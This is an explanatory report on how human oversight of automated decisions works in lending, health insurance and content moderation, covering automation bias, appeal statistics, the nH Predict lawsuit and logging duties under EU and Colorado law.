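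Cardiologists did better in a trial of AMIE, a medical language model. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5 per cent of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts). Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of them, and their assessments with its help contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations, such as a heart scan feature that the scan report didn't mention, were easy to check against the file. Checking the file would not help the translator, because the bank data in it are accurate.

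People may also fail to notice that a system has changed. US immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although such recommendations were now much more common. Their supervisors then overruled more of the officers' decisions to release, which made the officers' review less effective.

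### Discriminatory recommendations

Laws often rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for the study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

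One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, and people followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. People who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and became discrimination against women among those who used the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

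People ignored most of the AI's advice, but the part they followed was enough to pass on the discrimination. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were two steps apart, people picked the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Following the AI every time would have earned most of them significantly more, although Gaudeul and colleagues had trained it on the same applicants, which may have made it look better than it would be with new applicants.

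An operator who sees one pair at a time also can't easily notice a pattern. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes and clearer guidance on when to override.

### What good overriders have

The strongest evidence concerns private information, meaning facts the operator has and the system lacks. The bail judges who beat the algorithm used the information they shared with it much as the other judges did. But in a survey, they put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges also had private information, but could not separate what was useful from what was merely vivid. They cared more about demographic factors such as race, and gave too much weight to having an out-of-state address.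 They also became harsher after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Allegheny's call workers had private information too. They heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. New staff can't learn the job without the score if it is always on the screen. The equivalent at the lender would be to give operators a year of bank statements and the applicant's documents, and to train them on files with no score.

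Feedback should help, but the evidence is thinner. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. However, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation and over several rounds. Feedback in lending is also lopsided, because everybody hears about the default when an operator wrongly overrides a refusal, but she hears nothing when she wrongly lets one stand. She could easily learn to override less, whatever her true *q*. Lenders could correct for this by having experienced officers fully re-examine a random sample of the refusals she let stand.

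In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts give way to wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Requiring a report on every override adds this kind of work.

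### Deciding before seeing the answer

If an operator writes down her own decision before seeing the system's result, the result can't influence that first judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that this reduces over-reliance. But it may also make operators less willing to accept good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people whose answer conflicted with the AI's correct answer switched to it only 34 per cent of the time. Asking operators to decide first suits tasks where the operator is at least as good as the system, or has information of her own.

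It also takes longer because she has to decide every case from the beginning, so the lender might use it for only a few files each week.

### A second reader

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI decide separately, rather than having the person weigh the AI's advice. Their decision stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, twice as often as people who had to abandon their own answer to do so.

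When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did nearly 12 points worse than advice. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time across the datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses. But the arrangement catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a reason to hesitate before adopting it where operators are employed mainly to catch them. The study also tested the arrangement only by recombining old decisions on a computer, not by having staff work this way in an organisation.

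The method would take substantial staff time. Between 22 and 49 per cent of cases in the datasets needed a tie-breaker. If the lender used the method only for its 3,000 monthly refusals, at 20 minutes a file, the first readers would need 1,000 hours a month and the second readers another 220 to 490. The translator would still be refused if everyone looked at the same three months of bank data.

### Explanations and confidence scores

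The evidence is mixed on explanations, which software firms often offer as the remedy for automation bias. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, explanations went with larger gains over people working alone, but that comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted, and still followed the discriminatory AI.

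The kind of explanation an operator gets probably matters more than whether they get one. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator reviewing a refusal can easily check "No income between 1 November and 31 January" against a tax return. A chart of 40 weighted factors mostly makes the refusal look scientific without making it easier to check.

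Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding whether the AI or a person handles a case than for persuading that person. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team studied 227 radiologists. AI help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. It worked best when the AI was confident and the doctor wasn't, and uncertain AI advice did harm. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to doctors, who would see the AI's opinion only if they were unsure.

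In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people tended to adopt the model's wrong answers on low-confidence items, which supports hiding its answer in doubtful cases. Dividing the work between people and AI was also correlated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis, though again this does not show that it caused them. At the lender, however, sorting files by confidence would again miss the translator's file.

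A lender could also show operators the predicted risk without any recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges decided with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges felt safer releasing someone when the algorithm had recommended it. This is good evidence that a recommendation such as "refuse" affects people separately from the score beside it, but it doesn't show whether they decide better without one.

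### Planted errors and measuring each operator

Planted errors have the least direct support, since none of the experiments above tested them on decisions about people. Operators who expect a few wrong refusals would plausibly check more carefully. The mammogram study offers some indirect support for this, because it began with ten correct suggestions to win the radiologists' trust. But operators might also learn to spot the planted files and check the others less carefully.

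They could also help an organisation to compare its operators. A few judges beat the algorithm and most didn't, so an organisation would want to know which operators to trust with overrides. But even with hundreds of cases for the average judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm but not reliably identify them.

If four operators share the lender's 200 monthly overrides equally, each makes 50. An operator who gets 45 per cent of them right in one month could have a true *q* of about 31 to 59 per cent. After a year and 600 overrides, the range narrows to about 41 to 49 per cent, if someone has checked every override. Planted files give results sooner because their answers are already known. But they have to include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, or an operator who overrides everything will get the highest score.

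## Do people ask for review, and what does it change?

When operators miss a mistake, the person affected has to ask for a review. UK law and Colorado's new Act rely heavily on such requests, since people know their own circumstances and have the strongest reason to complain. Critics object that the right helps only those who know about it, make the effort to use it and receive a genuine review. Settling this disagreement requires figures on how many people ask and what happens when they do.

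Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't oblige companies to publish how many people request a review or how many succeed. The ICO wants UK controllers to monitor and analyse the results of their reviews, but its draft guidance on safeguards doesn't tell them to publish anything. Many American health insurers and the largest social media platforms in the EU do have to report on appeals, so their figures are better evidence of how often people ask for a review and how often they succeed.

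### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before some of the more expensive kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

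That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. If just one in ten of those was wrong, about 360,000 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

Some of the reversed denials may have been reasonable at the time because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The patient had to wait for the care either way.

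For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that 67 per cent of appeals against standard denials by the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers succeeded. This is lower than the earlier figures but doesn't show a decline, because it omits urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

In the same data, only 47 per cent of appeals succeeded in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two kinds of plan. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that knowing someone else may check a first appeal makes insurers examine it more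 carefully. The plans also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison can't prove that automatic review explains the gap.

Both sets of figures show how often people challenge a refusal of care, but neither separates automated denials from human ones. Insurers use AI to review requests, and a bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many they approve or deny with its help.

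### The nH Predict lawsuit

The main dispute in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is also how far software made the decisions. The families of two members who died sued in November 2023. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to wrongly deny members post-acute care, such as a nursing facility stay after leaving hospital, and that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the alleged denials as a violation of the members' insurance agreements.

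UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says nobody uses the tool to decide coverage. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson calls it a guide to what care a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. If that is right, the denials were at most AI-assisted, and the plaintiffs would have to show that staff followed the tool's predictions in practice, much as banks followed SCHUFA's scores.

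The company's own documents are probably the best evidence on that point. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later set a deadline of 14 September for the plaintiffs to file expert evidence in support of a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). At that point the court had not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true or whether the case could proceed as a class action, which might help members who never appealed.

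### Social media appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform that has removed their post, closed their account or left up a post they reported. In its first two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they gave an outcome. The rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN.

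The platforms supply these numbers themselves, and their accounts of how much they automate are unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared the platforms' reports with the EU's database of individual decisions. TikTok labelled 91 per cent of its decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

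According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81 per cent of them automatically. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,000 posts.

It is less clear whether complainants got a real second look. Meta says it took 0.9 hours or less to decide half of the complaints from people whose content or accounts it had restricted, on Facebook and Instagram combined. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge its decisions effectively, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission said the appeals process didn't let users supply supporting evidence, which made it hard for them to explain why they disagreed. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission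 is right, a Facebook user in the translator's position could not have submitted her tax return as evidence.

### When the platform refuses the second opinion

A user who disagrees with the platform can go to an independent out-of-court body free of charge, but very few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, in The Sun (Malaysia), reports that one of these bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has called the system "Europe's best-kept secret".

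Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the disputes that these bodies decided, but they probably lost many of them by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 per cent of them, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre found for the user. When the centre's staff saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. People who had lost an account fared worst. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of their cases but received the content it needed in fewer than 150.

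Winning may not change anything either, because the decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body whose staff co-wrote the article. Its complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases about TikTok, but in fewer than 7 per cent of those about Meta's platforms. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported a better result for the Appeals Centre. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the centre's reversals, not counting those it hadn't responded to.

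| Figures | First decisions | Challenged | Successful challenges | Automation of the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 4.1 million denials | 11.5% | 80.7%, wholly or partly | Not reported |
| Facebook posts, EU, first half of 2025 (Meta) | 23.8 million removals | About 9% | 35% | 81% automated |
| Facebook accounts, EU, first half of 2025 (Meta) | 108.7 million closures | About 3.5% | 23% | 97% automated |
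| Largest platforms, EU, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | Not totalled | 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome | 39.1%, wholly or partly | Varies widely; labels unreliable |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Not known | About 2,900 disputes decided after seeing the content | 59% | Not reported |

The Facebook percentages are approximate, because some complaints concern decisions from an earlier period.

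### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of reviewed decisions that are reversed can be much higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong, so the first row of the table doesn't show that insurers get four denials in five wrong. Suppose 150 of the invented lender's 3,000 refused applicants ask for a review, and 60 of them are among the 300 it wrongly refused. If the reviewers reverse all 60 of those refusals, the reversal rate is 40 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all the refusals were wrong.

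Applied to all 3,000 refusals, that rate would give 1,200 mistakes, four times the real number of 300. The system's true error rate is 10 per cent. A manager who divided the 60 reversals by the 3,000 refusals would get only 2 per cent, because that calculation leaves out the 240 mistakes that still stand.

The reversal rate can fall even when the procedure improves. If the lender wrote clearer letters, 600 people might ask, including 180 of the 300. If reviewers reversed all 180, the reversal rate would fall from 40 to 30 per cent, although they had corrected three times as many mistakes.

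An extreme example is Facebook's cybersecurity category, where it removed 1.58 million posts. Only 2.6 per cent of the removals drew a complaint, but Facebook restored 94 per cent of the posts that people complained about. Most of the posts that drew no complaint were presumably links to malicious websites, posted by people with no interest in an appeal. For bullying and harassment, complaints equalled 23 per cent of removals and only 17 per cent succeeded. Cybersecurity complaints may succeed more often just because they come from a much smaller and more innocent group, not because the category contains more mistakes.

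The same reasoning explains how TikTok can reverse 46 per cent of complaints and still claim, as Social Media Today reports, that 97.6 per cent of its automated enforcement decisions were correct. At that rate, 24 of every 1,000 decisions would be wrong. If users complained about 40 of the 1,000, including 18 of the wrong ones, and TikTok reversed only those 18, it would reverse 45 per cent of complaints. The two figures are compatible, but the second could still be wrong because TikTok assesses its own accuracy.

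Meta publishes a different measure, the share of automated removals and other actions that it later reversed. The share was 4.1 per cent for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta calls the figure an approximate indicator of accuracy and admits that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For example, a wrongly removed post counts as a correct removal if its author doesn't pursue an appeal.

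### Who does not ask

Some people, like the Michigan claimants who received no notice, never learn that they can ask for review. Others find the process too hard. KFF describes insurance appeals as complicated and time-consuming, and in its earlier research a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding terms their insurer used. A refused borrower may also find it quicker to try another lender, even at a higher rate.

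People probably appeal more often when someone else can do it for them. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed against 19.6 per cent of denials for ambulance journeys but only 1.5 per cent of those for medical equipment, according to KFF. Yet 64 per cent of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the ambulance ones. The ambulance scheme covers repeated, scheduled journeys, so a company that could lose a regular customer may be more willing to appeal than a patient who needs one wheelchair.

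Complaining can also carry a penalty. The DSA allows platforms to suspend people who repeatedly make baseless complaints, and Maynard counted 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in a half-year when it handled 7 million complaints. Many of those users may have been spammers, but the risk of suspension could also deter an honest user who has lost two appeals from filing a third.

The Medicare Advantage figures can't show whether poorer or sicker people ask for review less often, because insurers report only totals for each contract. The translator writes for a living and had a tax return ready to send. A cleaner paid in cash by several households might be just as likely to repay a loan, but have less evidence to send and less confidence in sending it.

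### A clinician before every denial

The most direct way to help people who don't ask for a review is to have a person check every refusal before it goes out. The Colorado General Assembly's House Bill 26-1139, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), will require something close to this in health insurance from 1 January 2027, subject to any referendum petition against it.

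Under the rule, an insurer that denies cover wholly or partly because it considers the care medically unnecessary may not base the denial solely on an AI system's output. A licensed clinician, licensed physician or other regulated professional who is competent to judge the clinical issues in the case must review and approve the denial. Someone must also check the terms of the patient's plan. AI may still help with approvals, so only decisions that can deprive patients of care require the extra work.

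The Act also requires the AI to use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances where they apply, and bars it from relying solely on data about groups. An insurer could not end a patient's nursing care just because similar patients usually go home after 17 days.

The legislature's opening declaration calls for clinicians to make these decisions using professional judgement, but the rule itself requires only "human review and approval of the denial". The rule doesn't set a minimum time for each case or require the clinician to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. A hurried doctor could approve hundreds of denials a day, like the clerk with 72 seconds for each file. The rule also doesn't cover denials on other grounds, such as when the plan excludes the treatment.

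Having a clinician properly review each denial before it is issued seems affordable in health care. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 800 full-time staff for insurers with 33 million members. Reading every refusal would be harder to justify for small loans. Even a careful clinician sees only what the doctor sent, so checking denials beforehand can't replace review on request. If a missing document caused the denial, the patient still needs a chance to supply it.

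### Checking refusals that nobody challenged

Random checks take less staff time and can estimate how many unchallenged refusals are wrong, which the reversal rate can't. After its 60 reversals, the lender has 2,850 unchallenged refusals, of which 240 are wrong. If staff examined a random tenth of them, 285 files, they would expect to find about 24 mistakes. At 20 minutes per file, this would take 95 hours. Allowing for chance, the lender could estimate that between about 150 and 330 of the 2,850 were wrong, and it would know that its reviews were missing most of the wrong refusals.

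The checks have to use information that isn't in the file, or they will repeat the system's mistake. Somebody would have to write to the 285 applicants and ask for a year of bank statements, and some wouldn't reply. Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its staff. If it published the results, users would learn more about accuracy than they can from the 4.1 per cent. But the checks would leave 216 of the lender's 240 remaining mistakes uncorrected.

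### Complaints by organisations

Organisations can complain when individuals don't. According to Courthouse News, groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium sent the Appeals Centre large batches of disputes about racist and antisemitic posts that platforms had left up. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70 per cent of the hate speech cases of this kind that it reviewed.

This works well on social media because anyone can see a public post, but a debt charity can't see the lender's refusals. It would learn of a pattern only if enough refused applicants showed it their letters, and those applicants are already more active than most. Organisations also choose their cases, so a 70 per cent success rate measures error no better than the lender's 40 per cent.

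### From one reversal to everyone affected

One successful request can help people who never asked for a review, if the organisation looks for others with the same problem. Suppose 25 of the lender's 60 reversals involve people who, like the translator, had been paid just before the three-month window. Staff search the unchallenged refusals for applicants with no recorded income and find 160. They ask each applicant for a year of statements and find that 90 were wrongly refused. At 20 minutes a file, the lender corrects 90 mistakes in about 53 hours, whereas staff found 24 in 95 hours by checking the random sample.

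The search would miss mistakes with other causes, so 150 would remain. But it is by far the most efficient remedy for a fault that many people share, and it puts the burden on the lender, which has the files. Michigan's review of its unappealed fraud findings was this kind of search, but it came years too late for many claimants.

An organisation has little reason to start such a search, because each reversal loses it money or embarrasses it. A regulator could require one whenever several reversals have the same cause. The lender's staff would also have to record the cause of each reversal. If the reviewer had closed the translator's case with the code "new evidence received", nobody would have known to look for the other 90.

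## What must be recorded, and who answers for the outcome?

The lender needs good records of its operators' overrides and its reviewers' reversals. A manager who suspects a faulty update needs to know which version of the software produced each refusal, and a regulator who asks whether anyone read the files will want evidence beyond the lender's assurance.

### Procedure, record and report

A written procedure sets out in advance who does what, which signals should make someone step in, what powers each person has, and how to escalate a disagreement. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, raises the question of who can pause the system and how quickly. The lender might let any operator pause decisions on self-employed applicants after finding the same fault in five files, and give the credit risk manager two hours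 to confirm or lift the pause. An instruction such as "Staff may intervene where appropriate" would leave the operator unsure when to act. The EDPS wants organisations to reassess the procedure whenever they update the system, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

A good procedure doesn't show that anyone followed it, so the lender also needs a record of each intervention. Since no manager will read hundreds of records, someone has to add them up in a regular report. In *Human review*, part of the regulator's AI audit toolkit, the ICO expects a log of overrides with reasons, and reports of test results to senior management. It also suggests standard procedures for reviewers.

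### The record of one override

Suppose an operator had caught the translator's refusal before the letter went out. A complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Application 1183; scoring model 4.2, in use since 11 January 2027 | Whether other files from the same version have the same fault |
| Output and confidence | Refuse; 40% risk of default, against a limit of 20%; high confidence | Whether the system is often confident and wrong |
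| Trigger | Form states income of £36,000; system found £0 | Whether the automatic flags pick out the right files |
| Who intervened | Operator 07; may approve up to £15,000; trained October 2026 | Whether the operator had the authority and training |
| Reason | "Paid in April and October. System read November to January only." | Whether the reason fits the evidence |
| Evidence used | A year of bank statements, requested from the applicant | Whether the operator looked beyond the system's own data |
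| Time taken | Opened 1 February, 10.40; decided 2 February, 15.10; 18 minutes of work | Whether a proper check was possible |
| New decision | Approve £8,000 at 9% | Whether the lender carried it out and, later, whether she repaid |
| Notice to the applicant | Approval sent 2 February; refusal letter cancelled | Whether she received the right decision |
| Follow-up | Cause: income before the window. Credit risk manager to search for similar refusals by 15 February | Whether anyone acted on the cause |

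Software can fill in the version, output and times. If the operator needs two minutes for the rest, the lender's 200 monthly overrides take less than seven hours to record.

However, an override log leaves out most of what operators do. At an override rate of 4 per cent, operators agree with the system in 480 of the week's 500 checks. The lender could have its software record which documents the operator opened in those cases, and ask for a written reason in a random few. Otherwise it would have detailed evidence about 20 decisions and almost none about the refusals that operators let stand.

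### How records can be misused

A reason typed three weeks later, after a complaint, is worth much less than one typed at the time. The system should therefore date each entry and add corrections beside the original instead of replacing it.

Reasons can also reveal too much about applicants. An operator might write that someone missed two payments while having chemotherapy, and everyone with access to the log could read it. Writing "temporary loss of income, see document 4" and restricting access to the document would be enough. The EDPS similarly recommends screens that mask sensitive data the operator doesn't strictly need.

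Retraining the model on past overrides is risky. The ICO warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce errors the system would not otherwise have made. If 110 of the lender's 200 overrides were wrong, as in the earlier example, a model retrained on all of them would copy more mistakes than corrections. The lender should have someone check the overrides it plans to use before retraining.

The log also records in detail how each operator works. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed or ask why operator 07 disagrees with the system so often, and operators who expect this will override less. But the lender can't make the log anonymous, because the ICO wants organisations to be able to re-review decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer", and that requires knowing which decisions that reviewer made. A reasonable compromise is to use staff numbers, have someone outside the operators'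 line management hold the list of names, and write down in advance when that person may reveal a name.

### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, they must include, among other things, the times of each use, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The article has no such list for credit systems, so a lender's logs could probably satisfy it without explaining why an operator overrode a refusal.

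Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Under the postponed timetable, these duties start in December 2027 for credit systems.

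Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a loan decision, because disputes can last for years. If an EU lender refused someone on 1 February 2028 and kept the logs for only the minimum period, it could delete them at the start of August. OQ's dispute over her SCHUFA score had lasted five years when the CJEU ruled. A lender has a good reason to keep the logs while the applicant can still challenge the refusal, because they are evidence it could use to defend its decision. It could still argue that the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but this use is a reason to count the logs as necessary.

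### Three years in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly chose a longer period. For at least three years after the decision, deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the Act. These may include version numbers and logs of changes to the system. Developers, the Act's term for providers, must keep each record for three years after creating it.

The difference could leave a gap in the records. If a developer documents an update in January 2027 and a lender uses that version to refuse someone in December 2029, the developer may discard its document in January 2030, but the lender has to keep its own records until December 2032. The lender would be wise to save a copy of the developer's documents when they arrive.

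The statute doesn't list the contents of a review record. The Colorado Department of Law proposed a list in August: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the evidence available, the reviewer's access to information about the system, the result, and a written justification. The list covered only reviews that consumers request, so it would not have applied to the operator's override of the translator's refusal.

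Records may also determine whether the law applies. According to Staney, the state presumes under the rules adopted in November that a score materially influenced a decision if the deployer looked at it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has gone against the system's output also counts.

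Crenshaw objected to a similar presumption in the October draft, which also required the output to match the decision. He argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because it would catch a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. That description is fair, but only the employer has evidence of what its recruiter did, so it makes sense to ask the employer for proof. A bigger worry is that employers will override a few harmless results just to have something to show. Staney reports that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules in xAI's challenge.

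### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people on which significant decisions are based. Article 35 isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 is, so a lender can't avoid the assessment by having a clerk sign the refusals. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

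Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or set the price of life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that sorts CVs. Among other things, the deployer must describe its human oversight, internal governance and complaint procedure. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whereas a controller normally has to share a data protection assessment only if the data protection authority asks for it.

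Both assessments begin as predictions. If the lender commits in its assessment to ten minutes for each file and the log shows an average of four, it should either hire more operators or correct the assessment.

### Checking the records

In its audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to decide before they test what results they will accept. The test plan should give the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for errors. The lender might decide that no more than 8 per cent of sampled refusals may be wrong. Its actual rate is 10 per cent, so it would fail and have to act. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual checks, and agreeing how long to use it while developers repair the system. An organisation that outsources its reviews should check that the contractor does them at the right stage and as instructed.

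The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether the reviewers' input is meaningful. After an operator overrides a planted refusal, the lender could falsely tell her that the system's income figure came from a verified source. If she then changes her mind without looking at the bank statements, she is deferring to the system.

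Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should record and analyse every override, audit their decision logs regularly, and have an independent third party audit the system, including the operators' role. Samples should include both favourable and unfavourable decisions, which for the lender means including some of the 7,000 monthly approvals.

The EDPS recommends root-cause analysis, which traces a failure back step by step. The operator missed the translator's October payment because her screen showed only three months of data. The screen showed only three months because the lender had bought the cheapest data package, and the lender had bought that package because nobody had asked how the system would treat irregular income. If the analysis stopped at the first step, the lender would retrain the operator and keep refusing freelancers.

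### Four indicators

Suppose the lender's monthly report gives managers these figures:

- Override rate: 4 per cent of the refusals that operators checked
- Reversal rate: 40 per cent of the refusals that reviewers examined on request
- Time per case: ten minutes on average
- Planted errors caught: 31 of 50, or 62 per cent

Any of them can mislead. A low override rate may reflect a good system or inattentive operators. According to DLA Piper, a high rate may result from bad training or a confusing screen as well as from a poor model.

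The reversal rate does not measure how often the system is wrong, because applicants choose which cases get a review. It can fall because operators have started catching obvious mistakes before decision letters go out, or because reviewers have started deferring to the system.

Time per case measures how long a file was open, which doesn't establish that anyone was reading it. If managers set a minimum of ten minutes, some operators will open a file and do something else until the time is up.

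Of the four figures, the share of planted errors caught comes closest to measuring skill. But the sample is only 50 files, so allowing for chance alone, the operators' true rate could be anywhere between about 48 and 74 per cent.

One refusal in ten is wrong and operators override only 4 per cent of refusals, so they catch at most 40 per cent of the real mistakes. This is below the range for planted errors. Either the planted errors are too easy to spot or the operators recognise them as tests. A manager who saw only the 62 per cent figure would overestimate how many real mistakes operators catch.

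The EDPS also wants organisations to document how often operators agree. If two operators independently decide the same 100 files and disagree on 15, at least 15 of their 200 decisions are wrong, and the lender knows this without working out who was right. Agreement is less informative, since both operators may have overlooked the same October payment.

### Provider, deployer, manager, operator

The provider is responsible for the system and for what it tells customers about the system. Colorado's Act requires developers to disclose known limitations, explain how to monitor the system and conduct human reviews, and give notice of significant updates. If the lender's provider knew that the model misread irregular income and didn't say so, the provider bears much of the fault.

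If the provider disclosed the problem and the lender ignored it, the lender is more to blame. DLA Piper notes that providers can make oversight possible, but deployers control many of the conditions that make it work, such as how much time and training reviewers get. The GDPR likewise makes the controller responsible for compliance, and an employee who merely follows the controller's instructions is not the controller.

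In discrimination cases, Colorado's Act requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If a court awarded an applicant $100,000 and found the developer 30 per cent at fault, the developer would owe $30,000 and the lender $70,000. The Act itself doesn't make either company pay the other's share. It also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the liability for the other's discrimination. However, a developer that met its disclosure duties can still rely on such a term if the deployer used the system in a way the developer didn't intend. Contracts, version logs and instructions are therefore important evidence for both companies.

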